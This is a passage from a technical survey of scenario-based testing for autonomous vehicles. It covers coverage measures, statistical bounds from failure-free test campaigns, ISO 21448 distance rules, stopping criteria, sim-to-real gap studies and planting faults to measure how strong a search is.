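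Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) combine several such measures in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*. They require tests in every cell, at the boundaries of the intervals, for every combination of two or three influential parameters, and for every known type of malfunction. To estimate a cell's success rate to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, they require at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent tests in that cell. For an error of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, that is 185 tests per cell, or 1.85 million for the whole grid in the example.

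They also report 100% coverage of the parameter space after 1,880 simulations of evasive manoeuvres, compared with at most 1% for traditional methods. Speed, time to collision and road friction are continuous, so the 100% can only refer to the intervals they chose. They assumed that perception detected every obstacle, so lighting and paint were not among the parameters.

Discrepancy measures how evenly scenes are spread, and it does not require dividing the space into cells. Every parameter is first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The discrepancy is then the largest difference, over all boxes that start at the zero corner, between a box's share of the scenes and its share of the volume. For the 10,000 cell centres, the box that reaches to 0.95 along every parameter contains all the scenes but only 81% of the volume, which gives a discrepancy of 0.19. The discrepancy of 10,000 random scenes is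 usually below 0.05.

If brightness and wetness are measured down from 1, the failing region is itself such a box, with a volume of 0.001, so any set of scenes with a discrepancy below 0.001 must contain a failure. Random sampling would probably need over a million runs to achieve that, because a discrepancy that low guarantees a hit in every such box of that size, not only the failing one. *Paracosm* (2019) reports that its test generator removed large unexplored gaps in a study with five parameters.

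Better coverage doesn't necessarily reveal more faults. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) describes a generator that chose road maps to cover more kinds of situation, and it covered more of them than random generation did in the same computing time. Varying the effort from 200 to 2,500 candidate maps gave coverage between 38% and 68%, but the share of runs that found a fault correlated only weakly with coverage.

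The choice of criterion remains unsettled. For *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles*, Tahir and Alexander (2021) collected 125 articles published up to August 2019 and kept only the 26 on coverage-based testing. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier finding that methods based on intervals or combinations have no systematic way to determine what level of coverage is meaningful.

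### The chance that the next run shows something new

A discovery curve plots the number of different behaviours seen so far against the number of runs. When it flattens, further runs rarely add anything. *STADS* (2018) puts a number on this by treating software testing like an ecologist's search for species, where each test is a sighting. It uses the Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised while breaking Enigma ciphers:

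chance that the next run shows a new kind ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of runs and f₁ the number of kinds seen exactly once. The reasoning is simple. If one takes any run out of the log, it would be new compared with the others exactly when its kind appears only once. The share of such runs estimates how often a new one will show something new.

Suppose a tester sorts 1,000 random runs of the braking example by the distance at which the detector first reports the car and by how smoothly the car brakes. The runs fall into 14 kinds, three of which appear only once. The next run then has about a 0.3% chance of showing a new kind. If no run has crashed, a crash would also be a new kind, so its chance should be no higher. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes using this estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next test exposes an error.

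This is an estimate with no safety margin. It would be zero if every kind had appeared at least twice, although 37% of campaigns of this length contain no failure. The definition of a kind also matters. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a run covers something new from the expected number of new items it covers, which is at least as large. If the tester counts pairs of intervals, one run in the example can add six new pairs, so the expected number can be six times the chance.

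*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to conditions that appear too rarely in a dataset. It estimates the share of operating conditions that falls into categories with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. In the running example, 20,000 random runs would reach about 86% of the 10,000 cells, but 95% of the cells would have fewer than five runs.

The curve flattens late, or never, when a system has many rare faults. Suppose the same 0.1% failure rate came from 1,000 separate faults, each with a probability of one in a million per run. In 10,000 random runs, about ten failures would occur, nearly all from different faults, and fixing those faults would lower the failure rate only to about 0.099%. The Good–Turing estimate would correctly stay near 0.1%, since almost every failure found would be new. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with such a heavy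 tail of triggering events, finding enough of the unknown hazards may be economically infeasible, even if developers have fixed all the known ones.

### What a campaign without failures proves

Suppose a tester draws n independent scenes from the operational distribution and the system passes all of them. If the true failure probability is θ, the chance of this result is (1 − θ)ⁿ. A 95% upper limit is the value of θ at which this chance is 5%:

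(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The approximation uses ln(1 − θ) ≈ −θ for small θ. After 3,000 passes, the limit is 0.1%. A system that failed more often than that would pass all 3,000 runs less than 5% of the time. The table's 2,995 random runs come from the same equation. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million passes, or almost six years at one minute each.

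The derivation multiplies the factor 1 − θ once for every run. This is valid only if every run has the same chance of failing, that chance matches the one on the road, and the runs are independent. An adaptive search meets none of these conditions. Suppose a search draws 100 random scenes and then spends 2,900 runs on dark cars at dusk, because the near misses there had the lowest scores. If it finds no failure, the rule of three would give a limit of 0.1%. But only the first 100 runs provide evidence about the rest of the scene space, and the limit for 100 runs is 3%.

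A search that is good at finding failures might provide stronger evidence of safety than random testing when it finds none. To turn that evidence into a limit on the remaining risk, the tester needs the probability that the search would have found a failing region if there was one, which is unknown. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) studied this problem for software fuzzing in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. Fuzzing runs a program on generated inputs and keeps those that reach new code. The chance of finding a particular error rises as fuzzing proceeds, an effect they call adaptive bias, so estimators for independent draws don't apply, and they propose new ones for fuzzing. For driving scenes, the simplest solution is to reserve part of the budget for random runs and base the limit on those alone. Importance sampling is another option if the tester knows the sampler's probabilities.

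### The distance rule in ISO 21448

The same calculation works for kilometres. ISO 21448 is a standard for hazards that arise because a function is limited, even when no part is broken. In its annex, a test fleet has to drive

τ = −ln(α) / A

without a hazardous event, where A is the accepted rate of such events per kilometre. Here α is the chance of passing a system that is only just unacceptable. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, point out that the standard itself uses the letter for the confidence, 1 − α.

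The standard's example is unintended emergency braking, which must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Suppose drivers in some country cause one such collision every 3 million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that unintended braking is no more frequent, the fleet has to drive 3.0 × 3 million = 9 million kilometres without it, which would take a hundred cars 75 days of driving day and night at 50 km/h. For 99% confidence, the distance is 13.8 million kilometres. Betschinske and colleagues say that this is 4.6 times the distance at the standard's own confidence level, which they give as 67%, although a factor of 4.6 corresponds to 63%.

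The rule assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant average rate, and that the test routes cover the relevant situations. If the car brakes once for no reason, the test fails. If the event was serious enough, the developer then has to fix the system and begin a new test. Betschinske and colleagues warn against simply extending the failed test. If the developer extended it to the distance at which one event would have been acceptable (4.74/A instead of 3.0/A), a system exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

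Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the distance, and none could fully replace road testing. Sequential tests allow a developer to continue after an event, but with α at 1% they can shorten the minimum distance only if they reject acceptable systems more than 92% of the time. In Bayesian statistics, the result depends on the prior, which is the assumption made before testing. A flat prior gives the standard's distance, while the widely used Jeffreys prior would cut 9 million kilometres to 5.8 million without any additional evidence. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted method for including earlier knowledge.

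The standard also allows testers to split the rate into how often a situation occurs and how likely the system is to fail in it. If a car approached a stopped car once every 20 kilometres, 9 million kilometres would contain 450,000 approaches. One computer could simulate only the approaches in 312 days, at a minute each. The tester then has to show that the simulated approaches match real ones, and divide the permitted error between the two estimates. If each estimate had 97.5% confidence, the result would have at least 95%.

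### Coverage, repairs and remaining risk

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that even 100% coverage leaves the residual risk unknown, because coverage measures which parts of the scenario space the tests reached, not how likely the vehicle is to fail. They instead estimate the probability of failure per scenario under the operational distribution.

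They also question whether finding more bugs makes a vehicle safer. A study of large IBM systems found that over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of these may help less than fixing one that causes frequent failures.

One model of testing and repair assumes a single failing region that a developer removes completely once a test hits it. If the region has probability q, the expected failure probability after t random tests is q(1 − q)ᵗ. Scenario-based testing divides the scenes into groups and gives each group its own tests. If group i gets tᵢ tests, each of which finds the failure with probability dᵢ, the expected failure probability is q ∏ᵢ (1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ, where the product is over all groups.

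Either method can win. Suppose a tester of the running example makes ten groups by sun elevation and runs 100 tests in each. The whole failing region lies in the group below 3 degrees, where 1% of scenes fail. Random testing uses the same 1,000 runs but draws the sun as often as the vehicle meets it:

| Share of approaches with the sun below 3 degrees | Random tests find the failure | Grouped tests find the failure |
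|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 50%, for example a van that drives around sunrise | 99% | 63% |

Grouping helps when the dangerous situation is rarer in real driving than in the test plan.

Zhao and colleagues propose accepting a simulator if, with a chosen confidence, its estimated failure rate is within ε of the rate on real roads. In their example, 17 of 500 road scenarios and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones end in a near miss. The confidence that the estimates agree within 2 percentage points is 83%, below the required 95%. Doubling the simulated runs raises it only to 91%, but an improved simulator then passes. A final batch of 50,000 simulations gives a near-miss rate between 2.69% and 2.98%, but this interval applies only to the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone give an interval of about 1.8% to 5.0%.

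Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the check is weak for rare failures. In 500 real approaches, the system in the running example would have a 61% chance of never failing, in which case a simulator that also showed no failures would match the real results perfectly. They tested their proposals only with worked examples and invented numbers, not on a vehicle or simulator.

### Rules for stopping

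In practice, developers combine several criteria. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study across several companies, found no universal rule for when testing is sufficient. Participants mentioned requirements set in advance, scenario coverage, certification results and comparisons with human drivers. Two described a saturation criterion, where release depends on whether the vehicle still behaves as expected as mileage grows. One of them said it was hard to tell how much road testing is enough.

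Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, turn saturation into an explicit rule for tests in world models and other generative simulators. They separate the conditions that the tester requested, those that the simulator actually produced, and those supported by valid runs, excluding duplicates and artefacts. A campaign may stop when three quantities are small:

- the growth of valid coverage over the most recent runs
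- the number of new kinds of valid failure over the same runs
- the width of the uncertainty interval for the failure probability

The share of artefacts must also be low, and no required condition may still lack evidence.

They applied the accounting to 1,219 logged events from the traffic simulator TeraSim, of which 690 turned out to be artefacts. They then compared ways of choosing 100 events from this pool:

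| Selection | Coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24% | 15 | 55 |
| Highest risk | 9% | 100 | 0 |
| Most new coverage | 24% | 17 | 58 |
| WM-Cov | 23% | 99 | 0 |

WM-Cov's selection formula penalises events marked as artefacts, so its zero in the last column mostly confirms that the formula works as written. The formula's reliability depends on the labels. In a check of 141 events, two sets of labels agreed in only 41% of cases, mainly because they differed on duplicates, but they agreed on which events were artefacts.

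Cui and colleagues also sent 360 requests to DriveArena, a generative driving simulator, with the planners UniAD and VAD. DriveArena fully carried out 304 requests and partly carried out the other 56. In one group of requests, it returned files but no response from UniAD, so counting requests would have overstated the amount of testing. The experiment measured how often requests succeeded and did not test the stopping rule.

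They tested that rule on a pool they had built to resemble a world model's output. It stopped after 66 runs, while selection by coverage alone took 109 runs and included invalid ones. But their description of the rule for this test mentions checks on coverage, new kinds of failure and artefacts, and not on the width of the interval. A limit on that width could have changed the result considerably, because if a fifth of 66 independent runs fail, the 95% interval extends about 10 percentage points either way.

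Without the interval, an adaptive search stuck in one corner of the scene space can satisfy the rule, because it finds no new cells or failures there. Adding the interval makes the result depend on the tolerance. In the running example, a tester who accepts an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate could stop after about 300 random runs without a failure, which happens in 74% of campaigns of that length. The tester could then correctly report a failure rate below 1% without having seen the system miss a pale car in low sun.

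## How well simulated failures match failures on real roads

Failure rates and coverage figures from a simulator hold for real roads only if the system fails there in the same scenes. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this problem and distinguishes two errors. A false alarm is a simulated failure that doesn't happen in reality, and false confidence arises when the system handles a scene in simulation but fails in it on a real road.

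### False alarms and false confidence

Guided search makes false alarms more common because it tends to find scenes with rendering faults. But each false alarm comes with a specific scene that the tester can recreate on a track or look for in recorded drives.

False confidence leaves the tester with no failing scene to check. If CARLA drew too little glare on wet asphalt, the failing region in the emergency-braking example wouldn't exist in the simulator, and even a million runs wouldn't find it. A long search without failures can make the tester more confident without making the simulator any more accurate. For a safety claim, false confidence is more serious than false alarms, which mostly waste work, although retraining on them can also harm a detector's performance on real images.

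The real failure rate R depends on both errors:

R = F · t + (1 − F) · m.

F is the share of scenes that fail in simulation, t is the share of those that also fail in reality, and m is the share of simulated passes that fail in reality. Suppose 0.1% of scenes fail in simulation, as in the running example, and all of them also fail on the road. If one in a thousand of the other scenes fails on the road, the real failure rate is about 0.2%, twice the simulated rate. A few dozen real tests of simulated failures give a rough value for t, but showing that m is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 real tests of simulated passes without a failure.

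### Seven simulated cases on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* describes an experiment with a Lincoln MKZ running Baidu's Apollo 3.5 at GoMentum Station, a closed test site in California. The researchers scanned part of the site to build a virtual copy of it in the LGSVL simulator. In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on.

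A Scenic program varied three parameters: how long the pedestrian waited before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and how long they hesitated (1 to 3 seconds). A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. VerifAI drew 1,294 tests from the program's distribution, and 2% of them were unsafe.

The team took seven cases to the track. Two were unsafe in simulation (F1 and F2), three were safe but close to unsafe cases in the parameter space (M1 to M3), and two lay in a region where all the neighbouring cases were safe (S1 and S2). A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. It couldn't start by itself after a set delay, so someone triggered it by hand when a countdown ended. Setting up took about eight people half a day. The table lists the smallest distance in each run:

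| Case | Simulation (m) | Track runs (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Of the eight runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation, five (62.5%; exact 95% confidence interval 24% to 91%) were unsafe on the track, and in one of those five the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of cases that were safe in simulation, 14 (93.3%; exact 95% confidence interval 68% to 99.8%) were safe on the track.

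Both intervals assume that the runs are independent, but runs of the same case share its parameter values. The eight unsafe-case runs come from only two cases, and a third such case might never have failed on the track. Both cases produced at least one unsafe run, so counting each case once gives two out of two, with an exact interval of 16% to 100%. The simulation still seems to have predicted track failures better than chance. If the six unsafe track runs had been spread over the 23 runs at random, five or more would have landed on F1 and F2 less than 1% of the time.

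The team took both F1 and F2 from the main cluster of simulated failures because the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce failures with long start delays. The 62.5% figure therefore doesn't cover failures outside that cluster.

The study doesn't show how many failures the simulator missed. With F at 2% and t at 62.5%, simulated failures that also occur in reality make up 1.25% of all scenes. If m, the share of simulated passes that fail in reality, were 1 in 15, missed failures would make up another 6.5% of all scenes, and over 80% of real failures would be missed. But ten of those 15 runs came from cases chosen for being close to failures, so 1 in 15 is probably too high. The five runs of S1 and S2 had no failures, which is compatible with any m up to 52%. Missed failures would be rarer than reproduced ones only if m were below about 1.3%. Showing with 95% confidence that m is that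 low would take about 235 track runs of randomly chosen simulated passes, all without a failure. At 10 to 15 minutes per run, that is roughly 40 to 60 hours on the track.

M3 shows that the robustness score of a single run can be misleading. Its simulated distance of 5.85 metres was larger than that of S1, yet the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy on the track. At least in this one case, the simulated failures near M3 in the parameter space indicated the risk better than its own score.

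### Replaying the track runs in simulation

Some of the spread among the track runs came from triggering the dummy by hand. To remove that error, the team extracted the actual parameter values from the four track runs with good position logs and re-simulated each run five times.

It compared the car's trajectories with two measures. The Skorokhod distance is the worst deviation between two trajectories in space or time, so two otherwise identical trajectories that are 1 metre apart at one point have a distance of 1. Normalised dynamic time warping averages the deviation over the whole trajectory instead. The table gives the average distance between the track run and its simulations, and the average distance among the five simulations:

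| Track run | Skorokhod, track to simulation | Skorokhod, between simulations | Time warping, track to simulation | Time warping, between simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, run 2 | 5.85 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 0.17 |
| "S3", run 3 | 5.05 | 2.83 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| F1, run 1 | 10.88 | 3.67 | 1.39 | 0.37 |
| F1, run 3 | 5.08 | 3.29 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

The second row's label doesn't match any of the seven cases. By the averaged measure, the real trajectory was 3.5 to 6.4 times as far from the simulated trajectories as those were from one another. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly. The researchers also had to move the simulated car's starting point slightly, because Apollo would not drive from the real one.

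A bound on the Skorokhod distance between simulated and real trajectories can in principle extend a safety guarantee from simulation to the road. If the real trajectory never strays more than 1 metre from the simulated one, a simulated safety margin of more than 1 metre guarantees safety on the road. The largest margin in the seven simulated cases was 3.45 metres (5.95 minus 2.5), but the smallest deviation was 5.05 metres. Even the safest case therefore had no guarantee, and the researchers say that the simulation isn't accurate enough to provide one.

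The five repeated simulations also differed from one another by up to 3.67 on average. The LGSVL simulator is deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. The researchers suggest that cases that vary little between simulations are more likely to be reproducible on the track.

Replays of the recorded track data showed likely causes for the six unsafe runs. In the run that ended in the collision, perception failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another, the prediction software wrongly forecast that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The other four were planning failures, in which Apollo alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and trying to pass. Test case F1 failed once because of perception and once because of planning, so the same case can fail for different reasons.

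The study is weak evidence about perception failures. Only one of the six track failures had a perception cause, and Apollo's obstacle detection relied on lidar, so the result doesn't show whether failures caused by glare or paint in simulated camera images would also occur with a real camera. The researchers gave causes only for the track failures, so a simulated failure counts as reproduced even if the real car failed for a different reason.

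### Later comparisons with physical vehicles

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compares the same test in pure simulation, with a physical vehicle in a virtual environment, with a mixture of real and virtual elements, and in a fully real drive. Comparing these set-ups helps to locate the cause of a disagreement. For example, if a failure disappears when the real vehicle replaces the simulated one and everything else stays virtual, the simulated vehicle dynamics are the likely cause. The study identified conditions under which failures don't transfer between the set-ups and which part of the gap was responsible. It used a small-scale vehicle indoors, and Lambertenghi and colleagues note that success with such platforms doesn't by itself establish that results transfer to full-size cars.

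Two comparisons described earlier involved full-size cars, and each illustrates one of the errors. The steering network in Munich failed only on CARLA's images, so its failures were false alarms. The retrained planner ReCogDrive avoided the pedestrian far more often in simulation than on the test track, which is probably a case of false confidence. The comparisons included only three and five real runs, respectively, too few to give a usable rate for either error.

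Developers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* think the fidelity a simulator needs depends on what it is used to test. A simulator may be good enough for testing planning but not perception, because lighting, shadows and sensor effects are costly or hard to reproduce. Good agreement between simulated and real failures in a test like the one at GoMentum, where planning caused most of the failures, would therefore be a poor reason to trust the same simulator's images.

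### Comparing images and outputs

Track tests are slow, so researchers also measure the gap between simulation and reality without staging failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues sort the measures into four families: sensor and perception correspondence, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 of the 235 studies report measures from more than one family. Even those 61 don't establish whether a difference in one family, such as in the images, causes a difference in another, such as in the test verdict.

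The simplest measure compares pixels. Suppose the real and simulated images are identical except that glare hides the stopped car in the real one. The car covers 29 by 24 pixels of a 1280-by-720 image and differs from the road by 182 brightness levels, so the average error over the whole image is 0.14 levels. Brightening every pixel by 2 levels would give an average error almost 15 times as large and probably wouldn't affect the detector.

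Lindström and colleagues measured how well detectors' outputs on rendered frames agree with their outputs on real frames, which is closer to what a tester needs. But an average over ordinary scenes can hide the failures a search is meant to find. If the braking system failed only because of glare, in 0.1% of real scenes, and the simulator drew no glare, the system would never fail in simulation, yet its simulated and real outcomes would agree in 99.9% of scenes. To check for false confidence, a tester has to measure agreement on scenes where the real system fails, and those are rare.

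### Finding the simulated scene in recorded drives

Recorded drives can show, without a test track, whether a simulated perception failure is real. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* proposes searching labelled real images for those that a Scenic program could have generated. The tester then runs the detector on the matches to see whether it fails on them too.

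An image matches a program if some choice of the program's random values reproduces the image's labels. If the program places a car 4 to 10 metres ahead of the camera car, a labelled car 7 metres ahead matches but one 12 metres ahead doesn't. The algorithm translates the program into logical constraints and uses a solver to check them. It checks features one at a time, in dependency order, because a single formula for the whole program soon becomes too large to solve. It must also determine which labelled object corresponds to which object in the program, and the number of possible pairings grows very rapidly with the number of objects.

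The researchers tested the algorithm on 700 nuScenes images with five scenarios, and asked three people to find the images that matched each scenario by hand. The algorithm returned every image that all three people had chosen, plus 20 more. Twelve of the extra images were matches that people had missed. The other eight were wrong because of label errors, such as a pedestrian on the pavement being labelled as in the junction. The algorithm took between 7 and 40 minutes per scenario, while a person took about an hour for all five, so it reduced the manual work but wasn't faster.

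*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to video. Its algorithm turns each road user's scripted behaviour into a state machine and checks whether the machine could have produced the recorded actions. It classified 16 of 20 clips correctly, compared with 12 for GPT-4o and 9 for Claude 3.5, though those models also had to identify the objects in the video. Label errors again caused the mistakes. In one clip, the action-labelling software changed a car's label from turning left to turning right halfway through its left turn. With eight objects there are up to 40,320 pairings to try, and the search exceeded its ten-second limit.

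Neither study ran a perception model on the matches, so they show that the search works but not whether simulated failures recur in real images.

The method compares only features that appear in both the program and the labels, and the nuScenes labels used in the 2021 experiment contained position, heading and type of object. A query with the nine-line program from the running example would therefore not compare sun elevation, paint or wetness, the three causes of the failure. The program also fixes the distance at exactly 45 metres, so the tester would have to widen it to a range before a car recorded at 45.5 metres could match.

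The missing labels aren't hard to add. The time and place of a recording give the sun's elevation, and people can judge paint and wetness from the image. Finding enough matches is harder. If real approaches followed the program's distribution, one in a thousand would match, so 20 matches would take 20,000 approaches. At one approach every 20 kilometres, that is 400,000 kilometres of recorded driving. If the detector found the car in time in all 20 matches, its real failure rate in such scenes would be below 14% with 95% confidence, whereas the simulator predicts 100%.

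### Agreement between simulators

Running the same test in a second simulator is a way to check a failure without real data. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which simulators gave results that differed from each other and from reality for the same driver-assistance system. If the results differ, at least one simulator is wrong about the scene, but the comparison doesn't show which one.

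When two simulators agree on a failure, it is more likely to be genuine if their errors are unrelated. Suppose both reproduce the genuine failure in 0.1% of the scene space and each also produces false failures in 2% of it. If their errors are unrelated, the false failures coincide in 0.04% of the space, and 71% of the failures they agree on are genuine. If half of the false failures coincide, for example because both simulators use the same car model with a faulty texture, only 9% are genuine. Simulators that share a game engine, 3D models or formulas for reflections are a weaker check on each other than two built in different ways. Both may also miss the same real failure, so a pass in both does little to rule out a failure on real roads.

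### Comparing the evidence a model uses

A model can give the same output on a simulated image and a real one for different reasons. Suppose a detector finds simulated cars mainly by the crisp shadow underneath them and real cars by their outline. Its outputs would agree on sunny days, but the tester could not assume they would agree on a day without shadows. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) measure whether a model relies on the same parts of a real image and its synthetic counterpart.

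For each image, an optimiser looks for a small change to the pixels that shifts the model's output by a fixed amount. The size of the change at each pixel forms a map M of the places that matter to the model. They average each map over a 16-by-16 grid and compare the real and synthetic maps:

D = (1/256) · Σ (M_real − M_synthetic)².

A distance of 0 means the two maps are identical. On a grid with only two cells, road and sky, a real map of (0.04, 0) and a synthetic map of (0.01, 0.03) would give D = (0.03² + 0.03²)/2 = 0.0009. The model would have shifted most of its attention from the road to the sky, whether or not its output changed.

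They took 96 real street images from the KITTI dataset and had ten image generators produce a synthetic counterpart of each, based on Virtual KITTI 2, a simulated copy of the same drives. The models were a steering network and two outputs of the network YOLOP, one for drivable area and one for lane lines. With ten generators and three models, that made 2,880 comparisons. If agreement in output implied agreement in evidence, output agreement and D would have a strongly negative rank correlation. The table gives the measured correlations. The last column shows how well D agreed with the same distance computed by a second way of mapping what the model relies on, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

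| Model | Correlation of output agreement with D | 95% interval | Agreement of the two mapping methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.22 | +0.10 to +0.34 | 0.13 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 | 0.87 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.19 to +0.02 | 0.11 |

None of the correlations is strong, and the one for steering has the wrong sign. On 60 further pairs from two other scenes, all three were close to zero. Safaei and colleagues also looked for comparisons in which the image and output seemed faithful but the evidence had shifted, and found 426, or 14.8%. If the measures were unrelated, the expected share would be 13.5%, so chance alone would account for most of these cases.

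A weak correlation could also mean that D is mostly noise. To test this, the researchers trained one copy of the steering network to read its answer from a small planted patch and another to keep using the road. Both copies agreed equally well with the original network's output, but D was 2.1 times as large for the copy that read the patch. D can therefore detect when a network gets the right answer for the wrong reason, at least for steering. A similar test for YOLOP didn't work.

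For steering and lane lines, the two mapping methods barely agreed on how far the evidence had shifted (last column of the table), so the weak link between output and evidence in those rows may partly reflect an unreliable measure. The drivable-area result is the most trustworthy, and it also shows only a weak link. On the additional scenes, though, images that looked more like their targets also had more similar evidence for the drivable-area model (a correlation of −0.41), so appearance had some relevance.

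The synthetic images were also poor. On scales where 1 means perfect agreement, output agreement averaged 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines, and three of the ten generators failed visibly. Whether right answers come from wrong reasons matters most for a simulator whose outputs already match reality, and this benchmark contains few such cases.

Safaei and colleagues limit their claims to single-camera images, three scenes in the main benchmark, ten generators and three fixed models. They make no claims about video, planning or safety. They argue that a large D can justify rejecting or investigating simulated evidence, but that a small D doesn't show that a system is safe. They also used D to try to train better generators, but found no significant improvement.

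A companion paper, *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), tries to make the differences useful for repairing a simulator. It averages the maps over object classes such as road, building and sky, and compares 2,126 real images with their Virtual KITTI 2 counterparts. For both YOLOP outputs, buildings mattered less in the synthetic images than in the real ones. For the steering network, terrain, walls and sky mattered more in the synthetic images, while traffic signs, trucks and buildings mattered less. A developer could start by checking how the simulator draws those objects. Neither paper staged a failure in both simulation and reality, so it remains untested whether failures transfer more often in scenes where the network uses the same evidence in both.

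## Using the search as evidence for a robustness requirement

Developers run searches to find faults, but a carmaker or an authority may also want to cite the results as evidence that a system meets a requirement. Suppose the requirement for the emergency-braking example is that the car always stops before hitting the stationary car. One failing scene shows that the system doesn't meet it, however rare the scene is and however the search found it. The tester should repeat the run to rule out a glitch. If the requirement concerns the real car, the failure also has to occur on a track or in recorded drives.

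A single counterexample does not refute a requirement that allows some failures. If the car may fail in up to 1% of scenes, 3 failures in 3,000 random runs (0.1%) are well within the limit.

### When a search without failures counts as evidence

A search that finds nothing supports a requirement only under four conditions:

- The scene space includes the conditions that matter.
- The search would probably have found a failure if there had been one.
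- The simulator reproduces the failures that the real system would have.
- The tested version is the one that drives on the road.

Bayes' rule shows how the first three combine. Let h be the probability, before the search, that the system has a certain fault. Let c be the probability that the scene space includes the scenes where the fault appears, s the probability that the simulator reproduces it there, and d the probability that the search then finds it. If the simulator produces no false alarms, the probability of the fault after a search without failures is

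h(1 − csd) / (1 − h·csd).

The table uses invented values, with h at 50%:

| Scene space includes the fault (c) | Simulator reproduces it (s) | Search finds it (d) | Probability of the fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 95% | 5% |
| 80% | 70% | 95% | 32% |
| 80% | 70% | 100% | 31% |
| 80% | 90% | 95% | 24% |

In the second row, the same search is much weaker evidence because the program and the simulator are imperfect. Making the search perfect lowers the probability of the fault by only one percentage point, while the better simulator in the last row lowers it by eight. If a software update has a 10% chance of introducing the fault, the 5% in the first row rises to 14%.

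### Planting faults to measure the search

For independent random runs, d follows from the size of the failing region. Nobody can calculate d for a guided search on an unfamiliar system, but a tester can measure it by planting faults and counting how many the search finds.

In the running example, the tester could add a few lines of code that delete the stopped car from the detector's output in one region of the scene space. The region could, for example, cover sun elevations from 20 to 23 degrees, paint brightness from 0.3 to 0.4 and wetness from 0.5 to 0.6, which is 0.1% of the space. The tester then runs the search with its usual settings and budget, without giving it the fault's location, and repeats this with many different regions.

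If the search finds 27 of 30 planted faults, its measured strength is 90%, but with 95% confidence its true strength is only known to be above 76%. To show a strength of at least 95% with the same confidence, the search has to find 59 out of 59 planted faults. Each planted fault requires a complete new search if the sampler reacts to scores. For random and Halton samplers, the tester can check whether any scene in an existing log lies in the planted region.

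The shape of the planted faults affects the result. Code that deletes the car abruptly at the edge of a region produces no near misses, so a guided search has nothing to follow. If the code instead delays the first detection more and more as the scene approaches the region, the scores lead the search there. A test with both kinds might give these results, which are invented, for 2,995 random runs followed by 1,000 runs of cross-entropy search:

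| Planted fault | Share of the scene space | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Scores worsen gradually towards it | 0.1% | 20 of 20 |
| No near misses | 0.1% | 19 of 20 |
| Scores worsen gradually towards it | 0.01% | 18 of 20 |
| No near misses | 0.01% | 5 of 20 |

The search found 62 of the 80 faults, or 78%, but that figure depends on how many faults of each kind the tester planted, so the separate rows are more useful. If this search found no failures in the original system, that would be good evidence against faults like those in the first three rows but poor evidence against small faults without near misses.

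Artificial faults may also differ from real ones in ways nobody has thought of. Earlier software versions with faults that developers have since fixed are more realistic, as is a detector trained without pale cars. Deleting the car from the detector's output also causes a failure whether or not the simulator draws glare correctly, so it tests the search but not the simulator. A detector known to miss pale cars in real glare would test both.

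### Rates and attackers

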